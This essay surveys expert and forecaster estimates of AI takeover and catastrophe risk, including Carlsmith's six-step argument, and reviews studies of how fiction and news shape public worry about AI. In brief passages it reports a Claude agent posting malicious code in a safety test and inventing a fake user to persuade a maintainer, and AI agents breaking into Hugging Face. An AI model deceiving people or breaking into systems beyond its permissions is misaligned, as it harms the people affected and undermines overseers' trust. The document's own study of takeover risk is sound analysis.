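The panel thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters, who are usually the sceptics in these studies, gave 70%. The causes they mentioned most were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

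People who work on preventing such disasters are more worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit they were attending. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the figure also covers dangers such as nuclear war.

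AI researchers in general seem to worry more about other problems than about an AI uprising. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of researchers in more than 90 countries, led by University College London. Of the 3,718 who answered the question "What worries you most about AI?", about 3% named a threat to human existence from out-of-control AI. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) each came up more often. One researcher wrote of worrying about what people do to each other with much stupider AI, rather than about a rogue superintelligence like HAL or Skynet.

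Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, said in a Toronto lecture in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

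A few days later, in an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers did not slow down. The two statements are consistent. A constant risk of 21% a year would add up to about a coin flip over three years,

$$1-(1-0.21)^3\approx 0.51$$

and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

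Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Those results are evidence of the systems' ability. He also gave an example of behaviour, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent then created a fake user to help persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

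### Two older studies

Most discussion of expert opinion still relies on two studies from before the current generation of models. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%.

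The institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few people changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuasive arguments. Some participants later blamed the format. They had to argue in written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time the original reasoning was hard to remember. The failure to agree is therefore weaker evidence of deep disagreement than it looks.

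In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave very high answers. Another group of respondents gave a median of 10% for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

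The second figure should have been lower. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Each respondent saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many had no settled number in mind and that mentioning a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

### Why the numbers differ

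Some of the estimates are about different events. A takeover in which machines kept everyone alive, as in *With Folded Hands*, would count towards Christiano's estimates but not the institute's panel's, which require deaths. Some panellists also argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, which suggests that they were counting more than machines seizing power. The panel's figures could therefore be higher or lower than those its members would give for a takeover. One person at the February summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

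The 3% in the London survey is the share of researchers who brought up the subject when asked for their greatest worry, not a probability. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity could still answer "misinformation", because it is already happening. The AI Impacts responses show that these views are compatible. When Grace's team asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. The London figure would also be higher if it included the 4% of answers about aligning or controlling AI and the 1% about disempowerment, though some of these may overlap.

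People answer an open question with what they think of first, while a closed question makes them consider something they might never have mentioned. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the pessimists' perspective. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Grace replied that researchers' views on extinction deserve at least one survey. Both are right. Together, the two surveys show that most AI researchers do not regularly worry about extinction, but many will not rule it out when asked.

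Estimates can also depend heavily on the format of the answer. In a related study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when researchers showed them examples of improbable events and asked for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, who have usually thought about the subject before, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if their estimates fell only a thousandfold, 5% would become about 0.005%, so the effect would be worth testing on them too.

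Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question as the AI Impacts respondents. Before the event began, the audience's median answer was around 50%, ten times the AI Impacts median. People who choose to attend an event or a summit on AI risk are not typical.

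The AI Impacts team tried to avoid this problem by describing the survey only vaguely in its invitations and offering participants $50, but only 15% of the people it contacted responded. The team checked for signs that the other 85% would have answered very differently and found none that would change the results much. The tournament was more visibly unbalanced, because about 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out.

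The least involved people do not necessarily give the most reliable answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though skilled in machine learning, know little about the basic ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether studying the arguments makes people more worried or whether only people who are already worried bother to study them.

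### Carlsmith's six steps

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoids this problem by breaking the path to catastrophe into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. In 2023 a group of superforecasters reviewed the same six claims.

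| Claim | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
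| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.051$$

or about 5%. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Carlsmith gave 40% both to the claim about safety being hard and to the claim about disempowerment. Someone who put each of these at 80% and left the rest alone would get about 21%. Someone who put each at 10% would get 0.3%. None of these answers is eccentric, yet the higher total is 64 times the lower one. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the claims, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

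Other reviewers differed even more. David Thorstad, the critic of the instrumental argument, estimated a total probability of 0.00002%, mostly because he gave 0.1% to the claim about safety and 0.5% to the one about disempowerment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, estimated 65%, more than three million times as high.

The exercise is more useful for showing where people disagree. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three claims, giving them a combined probability of 42% to his 21%. But their combined probability for the last three was about fifty times lower than his. They thought it quite likely that companies would build dangerous systems, but expected people to catch the problem before it became a disaster. They also doubted that permanent disempowerment would necessarily be a catastrophe, which is largely a question of ethics.

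Multiplying the separate estimates can give a misleading total. The superforecasters' median answers multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% when asked for the total directly. This may be partly because the medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the totals. Carlsmith also warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier claims have come true when they judge the later ones. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, that would be strong evidence that people were bad at controlling them, so the estimated chance of worse to come should be higher.

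Adding steps also tends to lower the overall probability, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. A person who never goes above 90% would give a ten-step argument at most a 35% chance, however strong each step was. Nate Soares, another reviewer, thought the argument should instead treat survival as the outcome that requires several things to go right. If humanity needed three successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its chance of survival would be only about 50%. Neither approach is correct in general. Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few steps can also hide how many things have to happen.

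Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, a little over a year after publishing it. He had called the original figure "highly-unstable", and the revision supports that description. The 5% is best read as a summary of what he believed in 2021, and readers can use the table to replace any part of it that later events have made outdated.

### What a check of 38 forecasts found

The usual way to choose between forecasters is to compare their past accuracy. The 2022 tournament included short-term questions partly for this purpose, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. On average, though, individual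 forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the present trend will continue.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25% and superforecasters 10%.

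This is a small reason to trust the experts on AI. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The real figure was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid change in whatever they study, and AI happened to be a field where that expectation was closer to the truth.

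The equal scores do not show that either group is right about a takeover. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so identifying the best short-term forecasters would not settle which estimate to believe. The two kinds of forecast may also require different skills, because predicting a test score two years ahead mostly means judging how far a trend will continue, while a takeover would be unprecedented. Predicting no change did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who predicted no takeover every year would also be right until one happened.

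Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover a 1% chance in the coming year and another gives it 10%, as Christiano roughly does. If the year passes without one, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only

$$\frac{0.99}{0.90}=1.1$$

Someone who had considered the two equally credible should now give the first a 52% chance of being right and the second 48%. Christiano's 50% forecast is easier to test, because three years of full-speed development without a catastrophe would count against it by about two to one. His forecast applies only if developers don't slow down.

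### Whether an estimate is evidence

An expert's estimate adds something when the expert knows more than the reader or is better at weighing what both of them know. Otherwise it mostly repeats the arguments as a number. A reader already persuaded by the reasoning about instrumental goals should not become much more confident on learning that people who accept it give high estimates. Nor should sceptics become much more confident by quoting each other's low estimates.

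The 59 estimates from the summit count for less than 59 independent opinions would, because the people there tend to read the same essays and know one another. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that this probably distorts his judgement in ways he cannot fully correct. In the tournament, the median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Taking a median does not remove an error that everyone shares, such as both groups' low expectations for AI.

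That error seems to be continuing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in April and May 2026 expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

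Underestimating AI's abilities is not the same as underestimating its danger, since a very capable system might still do as it is told. But the panel itself linked the two when it gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. As a rough illustration, ignoring any middle course, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would arrive at

$$0.25\times10\%+0.75\times2\%=4\%$$

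and someone who raised that chance to 75% would arrive at 8%. So forecasters who have been too slow to expect progress have a reason to raise their estimates of the risk, even if they have learned nothing new about whether machines would seek control.

A more promising use of forecasters is to ask what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. One group, made up of AI experts, put it at 20%, and the other, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together, they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views most. The groups' views on the risk were closer when they considered longer periods, which suggests that they disagreed partly about timing.

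The worried group said it would learn most from progress in alignment research, while the sceptics named the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. By that standard, the agents that broke into Hugging Face should have made the sceptics at least a little more worried. How much more depends on whether the sceptics would count power that the agents sought only to pass a test.

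## How fiction shapes public discussion of AI risk

Fiction could affect public discussion of AI by changing what people can imagine, what they think is likely, or what they want governments to do. These effects can occur separately. Someone can picture Skynet in detail, find it absurd, and still want strict rules for AI because they worry about fake videos. People who complain that films make the public fear AI often treat the three effects as one, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

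### What people can imagine

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024–25. None studied science or technology. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

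Students easily described bad futures, such as wars against robots, machine dictatorships and lives with nothing useful left to do. About a third at some point named a film instead of describing a future, as in "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vague or close to the present, with better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting, though only 15 said they liked it. Of the eight who said it had not influenced them, seven still mentioned it.

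Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures. They may be right, but their interviews can't establish the cause, because all the students had grown up with the same films, so there was no comparison group. Disasters may simply be easier to describe. Several students pointed out that a story needs conflict, and a world where everyone is content has little. The interviewers also asked about robots and AI together, which probably brought robot films to mind.

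Most students did not treat the films as predictions. Two thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic, while most of the others thought it exaggerated something true. They tended to place film-like disasters 100 to 200 years away, whereas Paul Christiano's warning was about the next three years. A few reacted against the films' gloom and became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot.

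Students in the second wave relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair automated decisions. Many had used ChatGPT or similar tools. Each wave had only 30 students, and no student was in both, so the comparison is at best weak evidence of a shift.

### What people believe

Even if a survey finds that film fans are more afraid of AI, it cannot show that films caused the fear. Fearful people may choose frightening films, or something else, such as age, may affect both what people watch and how afraid they are. Researchers can rule out these explanations by randomly assigning people to see different material.

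For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. About 19% said that AI could take over the world, while 51% said it could replace human jobs. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover.

The survey did find a link with how realistic people thought the entertainment was. Of those who considered its portrayal of AI realistic, 24% said AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who considered it unrealistic. The paper reports this link as statistically significant, but the groups contained only 455 and 175 people, and on those numbers alone a five-point gap could easily be chance. The paper's test may also have included people who had no firm view. It is also unclear which belief influences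 the other, since someone who already expects a takeover will probably find *The Terminator* more realistic.

Among respondents who took a side, 83% of those who found screen AI realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. Films show both helpful and murderous robots, and more respondents associated AI with the helpful kind. Science fiction can also make strange technology attractive. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans for *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* and found that those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of copying human minds into computers.

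A better design follows the same people over time. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. When asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet, while many more just said "robots".

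Watching science fiction did not predict how people's support for AI changed. On a scale from 0 to 4, each step up in viewing was associated with a 0.02-point change in support, less than the margin of uncertainty. Talking about technology and following technology news seemed to matter more. Among regular viewers, predicted support was 2.65 for those who never talked about technology and 1.77 for those who often did. But among people who followed technology news closely, support was higher for regular viewers (2.89) than for those who watched no science fiction (2.30).

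Brewer and colleagues suggest that frightening films make better conversation, while mostly favourable news coverage makes the films' plots seem far-fetched. That would explain both results, but all the combined effects together accounted for less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes. Following people over time shows whether the viewing or the change in attitude came first, but it can't rule out every other cause. The survey measured general support for AI, and a person can oppose AI without expecting it to take over.

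### What people want done

The most direct test of fiction's effect on policy views concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of frightening the public with science fiction. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in research published in 2018, which they summarize on the website Good Authority.

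Researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. Half the sample also listed the science fiction films and series they had seen, then answered questions about the weapons. The other half did so in the reverse order. If films shape opinion, the first group should have been more opposed to the weapons, because they had just been reminded of the films.

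Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. Carpenter had found the same in an earlier test of the name and concluded that people fear killer robots because such weapons are scary, whatever anyone calls them. The respondents' own explanations support this, since few mentioned science fiction and most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting machines decide to kill.

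The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They opposed the weapons more than others did, and the reminder increased their opposition. The first finding is only a correlation. The second is better evidence of causation because it compares fans who got the reminder with fans who did not, but an effect that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke. In their summary, Young and Carpenter call the effect strong but don't give its size.

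Their experiment could also have missed a small effect in the whole population. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error for the difference between the halves is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx0.06$$

or about six percentage points. And a reminder of films someone has already seen is a much weaker treatment than a lifetime of watching them. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that a frightening label created the opposition, but it can't show what people would think if nobody had ever made a film about killer robots.

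Other experiments suggest that fiction can change political attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. It would be worth testing whether films about AI have the same effect, now that people are campaigning to stop AI development.

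### Whether talk of doom distracts from present harms

Critics of the takeover debate often say that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that writers like Nick Bostrom tell wonderful stories about superintelligence, which make it easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

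In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its present harms, or about its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how serious they would be.

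The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings compared with reading nothing. A dash means the study did not use that measure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
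| Seriousness of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Running many tests produces some striking results by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number they ran. After the correction, only the two increases in the first row and the 0.18 in the second row remained statistically significant. The only result that supports the critics, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third. Participants in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms.

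These findings are weaker evidence about institutions. A person can raise both ratings at once, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A study of budgets and legislation would test that claim better than another survey.

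Messages about present harms may also be better at moving people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall.

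Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations and want the public to demand action on AI risk, including the risk of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the existential messages to come last. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so these messages could have persuaded many people and still come last. Nobody checked whether a message led anyone to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low ranking to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and their having nothing in their own lives to compare with a takeover. All three explanations are plausible, but the message test did not measure any of them.

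They also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After*, which did affect public opinion. They reply that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. On this view, a film can mobilize people when it shows a larger version of something they already know to be real. The researchers ran their test in October 2025, nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a new test might produce a different ranking.

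### Terminator pictures in the press

Stories about AI risk are hard to illustrate because a program on a server makes a dull photograph. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She objects that this leads people to imagine a scheming machine, when in her view real systems have no malevolence or human intent.

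Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the same complaint. A scheming metal skeleton also appears self-aware, but Yoshua Bengio points out that a dangerous AI need not be. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such images make an AI takeover look like a subject for superhero films rather than a problem for governments.

The campaign against autonomous weapons had similar coverage, with news outlets putting pictures of Terminator-style robots on articles about a possible United Nations treaty. Carpenter writes in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of the comparisons with science fiction came from the media and independent bloggers, not from the campaigners. But the campaigners did choose the name "killer robots", and Carpenter found that this name affects press coverage, though it doesn't change opinion. A campaign that wants attention therefore has a reason to accept the robot pictures that come with press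 coverage.

Pictures can influence readers, at least briefly. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw pictures of menacing AI, such as Skynet, or of friendly helper robots, alongside text that presented AI as either progress or a danger out of control. Support for AI was lowest when a menacing picture accompanied the alarming text and highest when a friendly picture accompanied the hopeful text. So a picture of the Terminator may well make an alarming article more alarming. But the experiment measured support for AI, whereas the researchers complain that the picture makes readers take the article less seriously. The picture could alarm some readers and lead others to take the article less seriously.

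The Future of Life Institute has responded partly by running a competition for stories about good futures with AI and helping to set up a contest for television scripts. Vicsek and Pinter also want more hopeful stories, but they would rather have groups of citizens agree on a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Such efforts might help people imagine good futures, but there is much less reason to think they would change beliefs about risk, since existing films seem to affect those beliefs only weakly.

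### Fiction as a political argument

In politics, people use comparisons with fiction both to dismiss dangers and to dramatize them. Opponents of a weapons ban dismissed public fears as a product of films. New York politicians used the comparison to dramatize the danger after the city's police acquired robot dogs in 2020. Nader and colleagues recount that the dogs reminded residents of "Metalhead", an episode of the series *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people, and that city council members quickly pointed out the resemblance. The police ended the contract in April 2021.

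This is the clearest case of fiction coming up in a real decision, but it doesn't show that the episode caused the decision. People also had ordinary reasons to dislike police robots and might have objected just as strongly without the episode. The resemblance gave them a quick way to explain what they disliked.

The same two tendencies appeared in 2026. Ben Bernstein dismissed the "rogue AI narrative" about the Hugging Face attack. On the other side, politicians could argue for restraint without relying on films, as the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen did in September. He called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had rules to prevent grave harm, including mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

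It is usually better to argue about AI risk without comparisons to fiction. "Metalhead" is not evidence that a police robot would hunt anyone, and military software isn't safe just because Skynet is invented. Comparisons with films can still ease a tense debate. Carpenter observed that jokes about science fiction let people who disagree about weapons laugh together.

### Why more Americans are worried

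Polls in September 2026 found widespread concern about AI as a threat to humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. These figures are not directly comparable because one measures concern and the other perceived risk, and neither is a probability.

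YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best comparison over time. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Sampling error could explain the one-point fall but is very unlikely to explain the 19-point rise unless each poll included fewer than about fifty liberals.

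Films alone can't explain why only one political group became more worried, because they stayed much the same for both. *The Terminator* was almost forty years old in 2023, and liberals and conservatives can watch the same films. Films may have made later news easier to picture, which would roughly fit the Budapest interviews.

There is better evidence that expert warnings shape public opinion. The Express Tribune placed its poll "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) connected a Politico poll with AI leaders' statements that their technology could destroy humanity. Timing alone proves little, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that reading about existential risk raises people's estimate of what AI could do. The increase was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, measured immediately afterwards.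 Years of repeated warnings could have a larger effect, or people could get used to them.

Incidents probably mattered too, since the attack on Hugging Face became public two months before these polls. Their effect is hard to separate from that of expert warnings, because people learn about both from the same news and experts cite incidents in their warnings. Polling the same people just before and just after the attack was announced could have separated the two effects much more clearly.

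The split between liberals and conservatives suggests that politics also played a part. In Brewer and colleagues' 2020 survey, Republicans were slightly less supportive of AI than Democrats. By November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues expected the Trump administration to favour technology companies and faster development. Liberals may have become warier of AI, and conservatives more dismissive of the warnings, because the administration promotes it. This is a guess, and general support for AI is not the same as fear of extinction, but it fits the pattern better than any explanation based on films.

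Growing familiarity with AI does not seem to have made people less worried about it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans' views of AI science did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more of them used AI, and that their strongest concern was unintended consequences.

The polls give little sign that Americans are mainly afraid of a revolt. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about its scientific benefits. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least some supporters must have had other reasons.
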